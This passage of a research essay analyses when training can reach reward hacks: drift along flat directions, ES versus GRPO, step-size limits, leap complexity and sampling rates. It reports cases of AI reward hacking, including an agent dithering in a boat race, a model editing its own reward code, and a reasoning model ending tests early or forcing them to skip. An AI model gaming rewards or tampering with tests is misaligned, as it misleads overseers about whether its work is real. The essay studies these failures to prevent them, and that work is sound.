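The second and third steps are needed because a flat direction is flat only locally. After many rounds, the network can be far from the anchor and still produce almost the same outputs on the chosen inputs.

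Steps can be random or steered towards a goal, such as making the network's internal activity as different as possible. To steer, the method multiplies the component of the goal's gradient along each eigenvector by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where λ is the eigenvalue and μ sets how small λ must be for a direction to count as flat. A component with λ = 0 is unchanged, one with λ = μ is halved, and one with λ = 99μ shrinks to 1% of its size.

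The networks found this way can have very different internal representations. In an image classifier with 22 million weights, a steered walk changed the weights by only 1.3% and lowered accuracy on a standard image set by less than one percentage point. Yet the resulting network's internal representations were less similar to the anchor's than an untrained network's were.

Such networks can also behave differently outside the conditions that the search holds fixed. Huang and colleagues applied the method to small networks that had to remember three bits, and one resulting network gradually lost its memory when the delay was longer than usual. In another task, in which a simulated fly tracked an odour to its source, a steered walk produced a policy that succeeded about as often as the anchor in the training conditions, and more often when the wind changed direction or the odour was sparse.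 A direction is therefore neutral only with respect to what someone measures, just as a mutation can be neutral in one environment and matter in another.

The share of flat directions was larger in wider image classifiers and smaller in those with more classes, but even the narrowest classifier on the hardest task had many flat directions.

### From sailing laps to dithering

Huang and colleagues used the same method to look for a reward hack in the boat race. An agent trained on the proxy reward finds the hack by itself, so they trained ten agents on the true return instead. They used PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and networks with two layers of 64 units. After 500,000 steps, all ten agents sailed laps.

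The search then tried to change each agent's behaviour while keeping its proxy return the same. For this purpose, matching the anchor's outputs would be too strict, since the actions have to change. The method instead holds an estimate of the return fixed:

average over recorded steps of [π_θ(a|s) / π_θ₀(a|s)] × A(s,a)

The fraction compares how likely the new and old policies are to take the recorded action a in situation s, and A(s,a) measures how well that action turned out relative to the other recorded steps. The search moved towards the largest average difference in action probabilities. Because a changing policy visits different situations, the search recorded new episodes every three steps, with some random actions mixed in.

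The agents' behaviour moved steadily away from the anchors' over walks of up to 120 steps, and the endpoints fell into two groups. At the three endpoints that differed most from their anchors, the agents had switched to moving back and forth over a single arrow, making no net progress round the track.

This is good evidence that a hack lies near some well-behaved agents, along a route where proxy return stays roughly level. Such a route isn't surprising, because lapping can turn gradually into dithering with no change in proxy reward, but the search found one in the weights of trained networks. The seven walks that did not end in dithering are weaker evidence that no hack lies near the agents they started from, since a longer walk or a different steering goal might have found one.

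The search was steered towards unfamiliar behaviour and ordinary training is not, so the search's result is not evidence that ordinary training would take the same route. Steering makes a large difference in high dimensions. Suppose that a hack lies in one particular direction, that all 15,684 weights the search could change are free to drift, and that every step has the same length. A random walk would then typically need 120² × 15,684 steps, or about 226 million, to move as far in that direction as 120 steered steps would. It would need far fewer if many directions led to a hack.

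The boat race also can't show whether drift matters for training on the proxy, because agents trained on the proxy from the start reach the hack without drift. Continuing to train the ten lapping agents on the proxy reward would be a more direct test. They already earn the maximum, so any agent that began to dither would have reached that behavior through drift or a temporary loss of reward.

### The random walk in evolution strategies

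ES has drift built in. In each iteration it makes N copies of the model, adds random noise σε to the weights of each copy and scores the copies. It then rescales the N scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and updates the weights by

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where Zᵢ is the rescaled score of copy i, εᵢ is its noise and α is the step size. Noise from good copies pulls the weights towards it, and noise from bad copies pushes them away.

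Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, split the resulting movement into a signal and a random walk. Along a direction that affects the reward, the scores carry information and the weights move towards a better value, much as in gradient descent. Along a flat direction the scores have nothing to do with the noise, but ES still adds up the noise vectors. Each weight then receives a random change with variance α²/N. Adding these variances over d weights and T iterations gives

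expected squared distance = α²Td/N

Hoy and colleagues trained a language model with about four billion weights on four tasks in turn, including arithmetic puzzles and chemistry questions. They used N = 30, α = 0.00075 and 100 iterations per task. The formula predicts a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after all four, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. Nearly all the movement was therefore a random walk, even though accuracy on the arithmetic puzzles rose from about 21% to about 75%.

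GRPO reached similar accuracy while staying much closer to the original model. Its distance from that model was 1.0 after the first task and 1.84 after the last, while ES moved 87 to 107 times as far. The GRPO and ES updates were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001.

Yet no loss barrier appeared on the straight line between the two solutions. Hoy and colleagues tested only three intermediate points, but accuracy at all of them was close to or above the level expected from the endpoints. Their theory predicts this, because the two models differ mostly in directions that don't affect the tasks. The size of the noise also supports this explanation. With σ = 0.0015, each perturbed copy is about 95 from the central model, which is further than the central model itself moved during the first task. ES can learn only if many copies at that distance still work.

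In an idealised, noise-free version of GRPO, the weights never move along a flat direction, because the slope along it is zero. Real GRPO has some noise because it samples its answers, but its squared distance was less closely proportional to the number of steps than that of ES.

A long random walk moves very little in any one direction. The distance of 87 is spread over four billion dimensions, so the typical movement along a direction chosen in advance is α√(T/N), or about 0.0014. By contrast, an RNA sequence of 20 letters has 60 neighbours, so a drifting population repeatedly tries every mutation. Unless the reward provides a signal, ES barely explores any single direction. Its drift is therefore a poor substitute for neutral drift in RNA if the hack depends on a few particular directions, but it could matter much more if a large share of all directions leads to the hack.

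### Slow drift from gradient noise

The random errors in SGD's gradient estimates can also cause drift, though the mechanism is less direct than in ES. A toy loss with two weights shows how it works:

L(x, y) = ½(1 + x²)y²

The loss is zero wherever y = 0, so the low-loss solutions form a valley along the x axis. The valley is widest at x = 0 and narrows with distance from the origin. Without noise, gradient descent that starts on the valley floor does not move. Noise keeps pushing y away from zero. The slope with respect to x is xy², which then has the same sign as x on average, so each update tends to move x towards zero. The weights therefore drift towards the widest part of the valley, even though the loss is the same everywhere along the floor.

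With a small step size η, the average of y² is proportional to η, and each update moves x by η times the slope. The drift per update is therefore proportional to η². A noticeable change takes on the order of 1/η² updates, which is about 10,000 for η = 0.01, ignoring constants.

Guy Blanc and colleagues proved in 2020 that this drift occurs near solutions with zero training error when training adds fresh random errors to the labels at every step. It moves the network towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. In 2022, Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora extended the analysis to longer times, of order 1/η² steps, and to other kinds of noise. They showed that, with noisy labels, the drift reduces the total curvature of the loss. The outcome is similar to survival of the flattest, but it occurs in a single network, without competition between copies.

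Drift requires noise that persists. If a network fits every example exactly and the labels are fixed, each example's gradient is zero under a squared-error loss, so SGD stops changing the weights. In policy-gradient training, noise comes from sampled actions. When two kinds of answer earn the same reward on average, one may score better by luck in one batch, and training then makes it more likely. These chance updates can add up, much as chance changes the make-up of a small population. But GRPO subtracts the average score of each group of answers, so a group whose answers all score the same causes no change. Drift between an honest answer and a hack that always earn identical rewards would have to come from other sources.

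These theorems concern supervised learning with small steps. They make slow drift towards flatter solutions plausible in reinforcement learning, but do not show whether a reward hack is flatter than the intended policy.

### Whether evolution strategies hack less

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported that ES avoided a hack that GRPO sometimes found. They trained a language model with seven billion weights to give short answers. The reward was

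−|length of the answer − length of a reference answer|

The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct. Training used only two prompts, one of which asked for 3 + 5 and had the reference answer "8". Any single character, even a meaningless symbol, earned full reward on that prompt.

GRPO usually penalizes the model for moving its outputs away from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. With no penalty or a weak one (a weight of 0.01), models trained with GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. ES had no penalty, and none of its runs hacked the reward. Its two best settings had average rewards of 0.889 and 0.919. The two GRPO settings in which hacking occurred averaged 0.867 and 0.871, excluding the hacked models.

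Each setting had only four runs. None of the eight ES runs in the two best settings produced a hack, but that result is still compatible with a true hacking rate of up to about 31% at the 95% confidence level. The comparison also depends on how well the researchers tuned GRPO. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, Qiu and colleagues report 37.3% accuracy for ES and 14.8% for GRPO with a model of 1.5 billion weights. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.0% for ES and 56.4% for GRPO with the same model and puzzle. If accuracy can change this much between implementations, the hacking rate might too.

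Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is that GRPO samples every token at random, which gives it many chances to produce a symbol that happens to earn a high reward. In their version of ES, each perturbed copy always picks its most likely next token, so random choices of token can't introduce a hack. The other explanation is a form of survival of the flattest. ES improves the average reward of the perturbed copies:

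J_σ(θ) = average of J(θ + σε)

A hack that earns a high reward only at one precise setting of the weights would have a low average reward, so ES would not select it.

The second explanation holds only if ES settles in broad regions, and there is good evidence that it does. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of trained policies and measured how much noise made half of them fail. ES policies tolerated more noise than PPO policies in every setting tested, from balancing a pole to moving through a grid.

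But the explanation also holds only if hacks are narrower than honest solutions, which none of these studies measured. In the boat race, it seems plausible that the hack is broader, because a dithering agent loses no reward when noise changes its choices on tiles it never visits, while a lapping agent has to choose correctly on every tile. If so, ES would favour the hack. The nonsense answers could be broad as well, because many different strings earn the same reward for their length.

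### Forgetting as a test of neutral drift

Qiu and colleagues also found that ES kept the model's outputs closer to those of the original model. Its KL divergence was 0.27 and 0.81 in the two best settings, compared with 0.86 and 1.35 for GRPO with no penalty or a weak one. Another possible reason for the lack of hacking is that ES changes behaviour less overall.

Later work doesn't support that as a general rule. Hoy and colleagues found a slightly lower KL divergence for ES than for GRPO on the first task they trained, but ES changed the model's behaviour more on other tasks. After training on mathematics, the median change on chemistry questions was 0.31 for ES and 0.01 for GRPO. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. The results varied between runs, and scores on a test of following instructions improved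 with ES and fell slightly with GRPO.

Abdi and colleagues reported more serious forgetting. They trained a model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, an older test of common sense. With ES, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to roughly 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady. By 500 iterations, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes.

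The timing fits a random walk. Once the reward stops improving, the signal fades but the noise continues, and the model drifts in directions that don't affect its performance on Countdown, though some of them evidently affect other abilities.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the link between distance and forgetting. In their experiments ES moved 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet performance on tasks outside the training set mostly held up. They suggest that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its training set of 200 examples. They also reset every weight that had changed by 0.0015 or less to its original value. This undid 78% to 93% of the changes but left performance on the trained task about the same. Most of the changes were therefore unnecessary for learning the task, as the random-walk account predicts.

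Nisioti and colleagues call the evidence on forgetting in language models inconclusive, and the studies differ in their models, training sets and number of iterations. Distance travelled is clearly a poor measure of harm by itself, because harm depends on whether the directions that leave the reward unchanged also leave unchanged the abilities the designers want to keep.

As with those abilities, training doesn't measure the true reward, so drift can lower it while the proxy reward stays level. The longer training continues after the proxy reward stops improving, the more time drift has to act. This decline alone isn't reward hacking, which requires a gain in proxy reward, but drift could also move the policy closer to a point where a small further change earns more proxy reward through a hack.

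The two explanations for the conciseness result make different predictions. If broad regions protect ES from hacks, adding ES-sized noise to GRPO's hacked models should lower their proxy reward more than that of honest, concise models. If random token sampling causes the hacking, ES should begin to hack when its perturbed copies also sample their answers at random.

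## Solutions ruled out by step size or by missing intermediate steps

Several theorems identify functions that a network can compute but gradient descent cannot reach under stated conditions. In some cases, the loss curves too sharply around the function for the step size. In others, learning only part of the function barely lowers the loss, so the gradient gives almost no direction.

### Why large steps cannot settle in a sharp valley

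Suppose the loss depends on one weight x and equals ½ax², where a is the curvature. The slope is ax, so gradient descent with step size η gives

x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires a < 2/η. At higher curvatures, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started.

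*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) uses a curvature of 20 as an example. With a step size of η = 0.09, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.8, so 20 steps shrink the distance to about 1% of its starting value. If η is raised to 0.11, the multiplier becomes −1.2 and the distance grows 38-fold over 20 steps.

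With many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-weight problem. If the curvature along any one of them exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size, training pushes the network away from the minimum. The limit therefore applies to the largest curvature, called the sharpness. Hoy and colleagues derive the same limit for climbing a reward peak.

Because real losses are not exactly quadratic, training can stay near a minimum that is too sharp for the step size. *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD* (Mulayoff and Stich, 2026) studies the loss ½x² − ¼x⁴, which has curvature 1 at its minimum, so the limit on the step size η is 2. At η = 2.2, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.30 and −0.30. If η then drops below 2, the weight settles at the minimum. With +¼x⁴ instead, the weight diverges once η exceeds 2.

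Random batches complicate the limit further. Suppose each step randomly uses either ½x² + ¼x⁴ or ¼x². The standard calculation averages over the two curvatures and gives a step-size limit of 2.4, but Mulayoff and Stich prove that the expected distance from the minimum grows without bound for any step size η above 2. A few extreme runs can make an average grow, so a typical run may still be stable.

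### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the slope from all the training examples at once. The sharpness tended to rise to 2/η and then stay at or just above it. The loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability.

Without the limit imposed by the step size, sharpness can rise much further. When a VGG network was trained with steps small enough to approximate continuous descent, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping such a network below the limit throughout training would require a step size under 0.0009. The limit rises as the step size falls. When the step size was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through one run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again. A solution that is too sharp to reach early in training can therefore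 become reachable after the step size falls.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam change the limit because they rescale the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that the limit then applies to the rescaled curvature. For Adam it is

(2 + 2β)/((1 − β)η)

where β sets how much each step carries over from earlier ones. The usual value of β = 0.9 gives 38/η. According to *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the limit is also 38/η for several of Adam's variants, but only 2/η for RMSProp, which has no momentum.

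Instability keeps plain gradient descent out of sharp regions, but Adam can keep moving into them because it adjusts how it rescales its updates as the curvature rises. A hack that is too sharp for plain gradient descent may therefore be stable under Adam.

Most large language models train with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs, with models of up to 787 million weights, in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected for directions that curve downwards, and simulated training at a range of step sizes. At many checkpoints, the simulation became unstable at a step size close to the one in use. It stayed stable at the step size in use when batches were small or after the step size had been cut enough.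 In a run with an excessively high peak step size of 0.04, the estimated stability limit averaged a tenth of the step size in use, but the real run still finished, with a higher loss.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such approximations. Without the correction, Cai and colleagues' simulations diverge at every step size, while real training remains stable. But *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (2026) reports that *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) argues that local quadratic models predict a language model's training results well.

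There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. In *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023) trained agents on simplified Atari games with DQN, a reward-predicting method like Rainbow. The sharpness rose to the limit and stayed near it when the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but levelled off below the limit when the agent learned from its own games. With C51, a related algorithm, the sharpness followed no consistent pattern and sometimes went far above the limit. Neither algorithm is a policy-gradient method, so these results don't establish how much the limit constrains methods such as GRPO.

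### Which functions a stable solution can compute

To rule out a function, researchers have to show that every weight setting that computes it is too sharp. Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, do this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If such a network fits its training data exactly, under a squared-error loss, and is stable at step size η, then

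Σ |aᵢ|gᵢ ≤ 1/η − 1/2

Here aᵢ combines the sizes of unit i's incoming and outgoing weights, and gᵢ depends on the training data and on where the unit switches on. Each unit puts a bend in the function, so the sum measures how sharply the function bends. The limit is 9.5 for a step size of η = 0.1 and 1.5 for η = 0.5, so larger steps require smoother functions.

Nacson and colleagues also identify a function that stable networks of this kind cannot approximate closely at any fixed step size. It is a pyramid, equal to 1 at the centre and falling in straight lines to 0:

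p(x) = max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|), with at least two inputs

A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function, including the pyramid. However, as the approximation improves, the solution becomes too sharp for gradient descent to converge to. A network with two hidden layers can compute the pyramid exactly, and gradient descent can converge to that solution.

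The bound is much weaker for behaviour on rare inputs. For a unit that is active on a minority of the training inputs, gᵢ includes the square of that share. Other things being equal, a unit active on 1% of inputs adds 1/2,500 as much to the sum as one active on half of them, so it can have very large weights.

In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 512 noisy examples of a simple linear function with ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9, each unit ended up active on at most a tenth of the data but kept large weights, and the network's error was about 1.1. With smaller steps and a penalty on large weights, the error was 0.055. Because the runs differed in both step size and weight penalty, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either, but the first run alone shows that a large step size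 did not prevent a poor solution.

A reward hack may affect only a few unusual situations, so a policy could behave very differently in those situations and still satisfy the bound.

The bound can also loosen when the network is confident in its predictions. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) derives a similar result for classifiers with one input, in which only the examples the network classifies with low confidence contribute to the bound. Policies that choose nearly the same action every time might similarly escape a step-size limit, though the theorem does not cover them.

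### Targets that give almost no gradient

Even with a suitable step size, gradient descent needs a gradient large enough to follow. Parity is a standard example of a function that barely provides one. Let the input be a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the correct answer be the product of a few of them, such as z₁z₂z₃z₄. Flipping any one of those four numbers flips the answer, so someone who knows only three of them can predict it no better than chance.

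With a squared-error loss, the correct answers y affect the gradient for a weight w only through

average of y × ∂f/∂w

which is the correlation between the answers and the sensitivity of the network's output f to that weight. Any two different parities have zero correlation with each other. If the sensitivity has an average square of at most 1, its squared correlations with all the parities can therefore add up to at most 1.

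There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four inputs out of 100, so the typical correlation with one of these parities is at most about 1/1,980. Detecting a correlation that small takes about four million examples. For parities of 50 inputs out of 100, the typical correlation is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any feasible number of examples.

The obstacle here is a plateau rather than a barrier of higher loss. Functions that use the wrong inputs all have about the same loss, so a path on which the loss never rises may well lead to the target. That path would count as navigable, even though the gradient gives almost no information about which direction leads to the target.

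### Staircases and leaps

Compare two targets that both depend on the same four inputs:

- z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

Gradient descent learns the longer function much faster. Its first term, z₁, correlates strongly with the answers from the start. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ provides a clear signal about z₂, and each further term does the same for one more input.

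*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures this difference with the leap complexity. To compute it, one writes the target as a sum of products, adds the products one at a time, and counts how many new inputs each one brings in. The leap is the largest of these counts, with the products added in the order that makes the largest count as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product.

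They conjecture that a target with leap L takes roughly

d^max(L − 1, 1)

training steps, with a fresh example at each step. For 100 inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this means about 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the single product. An intermediate term can save far more. A product of eight inputs would take about 10¹⁴ steps, but adding the product of its first four inputs to the target cuts this to about a million.

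In one experiment, a neural network with 100 inputs was trained to output the sum of the first input and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in stages, with long plateaus between them. During a plateau, the network's weights move slowly along a very weak gradient, whereas Fontana and Schuster's RNA population drifted randomly between its jumps in fitness.

The extra terms in a staircase are rewarded intermediate steps, like the partial resemblance that led the RNA population to the cloverleaf. Without them, the network has to find all the inputs at once.

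A target that requires several conditions at once can still have a small leap. Suppose a hack pays off only in situations that have all four of a set of features, each present half the time. The hack works in 1 out of 16 situations overall, but in 1 out of 8 of those with the first feature. Each feature is informative by itself, so the leap is 1. With 20 such features, the hack would work in only about one situation in a million. The signal would again be tiny because success is so rare, even though the leap would still be 1.

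The general formula for the number of steps remains a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues prove a version for networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed inputs, a particular family of targets and a modified form of SGD that trains one layer at a time. They expect that reusing examples would reduce the number needed. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), proved that such networks can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if the target has a leap of 1. A leap of 1 is also nearly sufficient, with exceptions for certain symmetric targets.

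### Evolution as a form of learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a formal model of evolution in 2009, which *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) describes. An organism is a function r that responds to each situation x with +1 or −1, and an ideal function f gives the best response. The organism's performance is

average of r(x)f(x)

which is 1 if the two functions always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. In each generation, mutation produces variants of r, and selection picks one that performs clearly better or, if there is none, one that performs about as well. A class of functions is evolvable if some mutation scheme can get close to any ideal function in the class with a feasible number of generations, variants and trials. "Feasible" here means that the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

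In 2008, working from an earlier version of Valiant's model, Vitaly Feldman proved that the evolvable classes are exactly those that an algorithm can learn from correlational statistical queries. *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) defines these as queries in which the learner chooses a function G with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of G(x)f(x), to within a stated tolerance, without seeing individual examples.

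One direction of the proof is simple, because an organism's performance is the answer to such a query. For the other direction, Feldman designed mutations that carry out the queries. Roughly, a variant survives only if a correlation exceeds a threshold, so the survivors record the answers.

*Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that the equivalence still holds even if performance may never fall much below its starting level. Forbidding large drops in performance therefore does not shrink the set of evolvable classes, as long as the mutation scheme can be designed for the purpose.

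The theorem is relevant to neural networks because the average of y × ∂f/∂w is also a correlational query, up to scale. If gradient descent uses only such averages, with limited precision and a feasible number of steps, it cannot learn any class that evolution in Valiant's model cannot learn, such as the class of all parities. Slightly more than 100 error-free examples contain enough information to identify a parity of 100 inputs by linear algebra, but neither evolution nor this kind of gradient descent can use the examples in that way.

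Evolvability does not imply that gradient descent on a given network will succeed, because a class is evolvable if a single mutation scheme works, even one designed especially for it. SGD with small batches also receives more information than averages, and researchers have built unusual networks that use this information to carry out other learning algorithms. Abbe and colleagues exclude such networks by assuming ordinary ones with random starting weights.

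The theorem also assumes a fixed distribution of situations, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning changes which situations it encounters. The theorem applies to classes of functions, so it cannot prove that one particular hack is unreachable. A class that contains only one known function is trivially evolvable, because the mutation scheme can produce that function directly.

### Applying the results to a particular hack

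To apply the step-size limit, researchers need weights that already compute the hack, as they do when testing for mode connectivity. They could measure the sharpness at those weights, accounting for the optimiser's rescaling, and compare it with the limit for the smallest step size in the planned run. If the sharpness is well above the limit, training is unlikely to settle at those weights, but it might still circle around them or find flatter weights that compute the same policy. Designers who deploy a checkpoint from the middle of a run could also get a model that hacks, even if training would not have stayed at those weights. A sharpness below the limit shows only that the step size does not prevent training from settling there.

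Leap complexity suggests checking whether partial versions of the hack earn extra reward. If they do, training can move toward the full hack in steps, although Kaznatcheev's landscapes show that a rising path can still be impractically long. Designers may also supply missing steps by accident, as when a training curriculum leads a model from mild hacks to worse ones.

The assumption of random starting weights matters most for language models. If a pretrained model already has an internal feature equal to z₁z₂z₃z₄, the remaining leap is 1 instead of 4. Similarly, a coding model that already recognises test files does not have to learn to do so from reward before it can tamper with them. A leap calculated from the raw text could therefore greatly overestimate how hard the hack is to learn.

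These results rule out a hack most clearly when it depends on an arbitrary, complicated rule. If a loophole opened only when the product of 50 secretly chosen inputs out of 100 was +1, an ordinary network with random starting weights would almost never learn when to use it. Known hacks usually follow much simpler rules, such as padding an answer or going back and forth over one arrow.

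## Hacks must be sampled before training can reinforce them

Leap complexity describes training in which every example comes with a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the policy is trained on behaviour it samples itself, so a hack it never samples adds nothing to the policy-gradient estimate, however large the reward would have been.

The probability q that a sampled answer is a successful hack plays much the same role as Schaper and Louis's φ, the chance that a mutation produces a particular new shape.

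### From policy gradients to replicators

Consider one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. A tabular softmax policy stores a separate number θᵢ for each answer i and gives that answer the probability

πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

If answer i earns reward rᵢ, the average reward is J = Σ πᵢrᵢ. Its slope with respect to θᵢ, which *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also derives, is

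∂J/∂θᵢ = πᵢ(rᵢ − J)

An answer's push is therefore proportional to its probability. If a hack has probability 0.0001 and earns 1, while every other answer earns 0, the hack gets an average push of about 0.0001.

Training estimates this slope from samples, and its small average value comes from rare, large changes. Each sampled answer a changes θᵢ in proportion to (rₐ − J)(1 − πᵢ) if a is answer i, and to −(rₐ − J)πᵢ otherwise. A sampled hack changes its own θᵢ by almost 1, while the other 9,999 samples in 10,000 barely change it. If no sample contains the hack, it gets no direct reinforcement, though its probability can still shift a little because probabilities must add up to one. For example, penalising a common wrong answer leaves more probability for the other answers.

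Evolutionary biologists describe selection without mutation by the replicator equation. If type i makes up a share xᵢ of a population and has fitness fᵢ, and the average fitness is f̄, then its share changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Types that are fitter than average spread, but a type with a share of zero stays at zero.

A variant called natural policy gradient gives exactly this equation for a tabular softmax policy. It corrects the gradient for how strongly each θᵢ affects the probabilities, using the Fisher information matrix F = diag(π) − ππᵀ. Multiplying F by the list of rewards r gives the slopes above, so ∇J = Fr. Natural policy gradient undoes the multiplication by F, which leaves

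dθᵢ/dt = rᵢ

apart from a constant added to every θᵢ, which has no effect on the probabilities. Differentiating the softmax then gives

dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ(dθᵢ/dt − Σⱼ πⱼ dθⱼ/dt) = πᵢ(rᵢ − J)

This is the replicator equation with probability in place of population share and reward in place of fitness. With steps of finite size η, each update multiplies an answer's probability by exp(ηrᵢ) and rescales the total to one, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives this form of the update for problems with many states.

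Ordinary policy gradient favours common answers even more than natural policy gradient does. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1, the only alternative earns 0, and the hack starts with probability 0.0001. With a step size of 0.1 and exact gradients, natural policy gradient takes about 92 steps to raise the hack's probability to one half, whereas ordinary policy gradient takes about 50,000. When two answers earn equal rewards, natural policy gradient keeps their ratio constant, as the replicator equation describes, whereas ordinary policy gradient increases the more common answer's share because that answer receives larger updates. A model trained with ordinary policy gradient therefore shifts further towards whichever it already prefers of a hack and an equally rewarded honest answer, which resembles the arrival of the frequent in RNA.

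The equivalence is exact only in the tabular case. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses it to design an update for neural networks, but answers in a network share weights, so their probabilities can't change independently. A softmax also gives every answer some positive probability, so a hack is "absent" when its expected count among the samples is far below one, just as a rare type can be missing from a finite population.

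### How many samples a rare hack needs

If samples are independent, the chance of at least one hack among K of them is

1 − (1 − q)^K

If the probability of a hack in each sample is q = 0.0001, a training step with 16,000 samples will contain 1.6 hacks on average and has about an 80% chance of containing at least one. Over ten steps, the chance of seeing none falls to about one in nine million. A tester would probably miss this behaviour in 1,000 trials, but it is almost certain to appear in the first few steps of a large run.

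When Kq is small and q stays constant, the median number of steps before the first hack is about ln 2/(Kq), which has the same form as Schaper and Louis's discovery time. With K = 16,000 samples per step and q = 0.00000001, the median is about 4,300 steps.

One hack in a batch is enough for reinforcement only if it earns more than the answers it is compared with. GRPO makes this comparison within each group of answers to a prompt, using a quantity called the advantage:

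advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Every numerator is zero if all the answers fail or all of them succeed, so such a group gives the model no reward signal.

GRPO reinforces hacks most strongly on problems that the model can't solve. In a group of 16 where one answer hacks successfully and the rest fail, the hack's advantage is about 3.9. That advantage drops to about 0.9 if eight of the other answers solve the problem honestly, and to zero if all 15 do.

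### When training on one behaviour raises another

A hack can become more likely without being sampled, because every answer depends on the same weights. The simplified form of the simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to their programming runs shows the difference. It tracks the probability of each kind of behaviour on each prompt and updates it by

new probability ∝ α × old probability + β

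The factor α amplifies or suppresses what the model already does on that prompt, as selection does. The term β adds the effect of reinforcement on other prompts, so it can raise a behaviour that starts at zero. The three prompts with the largest estimated β all had sampled answers that took shortcuts. One answer returned memorised results for three particular inputs and zero for everything else.

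The best-known demonstration of such spread is a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained a language model on a curriculum of increasingly serious ways to game a reward, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then placed the model in an environment that was not in the curriculum, where it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model that had not been trained on the curriculum never did so in 100,000 trials.

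The second rate is only 0.14%, but it is more than forty times the highest rate statistically compatible with the first result. At the second rate, a training step with 16,000 samples would contain about 22 such edits, whereas before it might have contained none. An estimate of q made before the curriculum would not have reflected this change.

Rewarding one behaviour can also change unrewarded behaviour, because both depend on the same weights. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes rewarding a small language model for using the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest. The share of stories with the word "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, although "iron" earned no reward. The company suggests that the model had switched to a kind of story in which both words fit. Rewarding "copper", which already fits a forest story, had almost no such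 side effects.

### When hacks take off

In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues varied the capability of reinforcement learning agents in several environments with flawed rewards. They changed the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold. One possible reason is that a weaker agent can't carry out the hack at all, so its probability q of sampling the hack is practically zero until it becomes capable enough.

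Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 on hacks that a large reasoning model found while training on programming tasks. Many worked on only one or a few unusual problems, but two worked in every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the tests skip. The model came to use both systematically. A hack that works everywhere has far more chances to appear, and each success reinforces it for all the other tasks.

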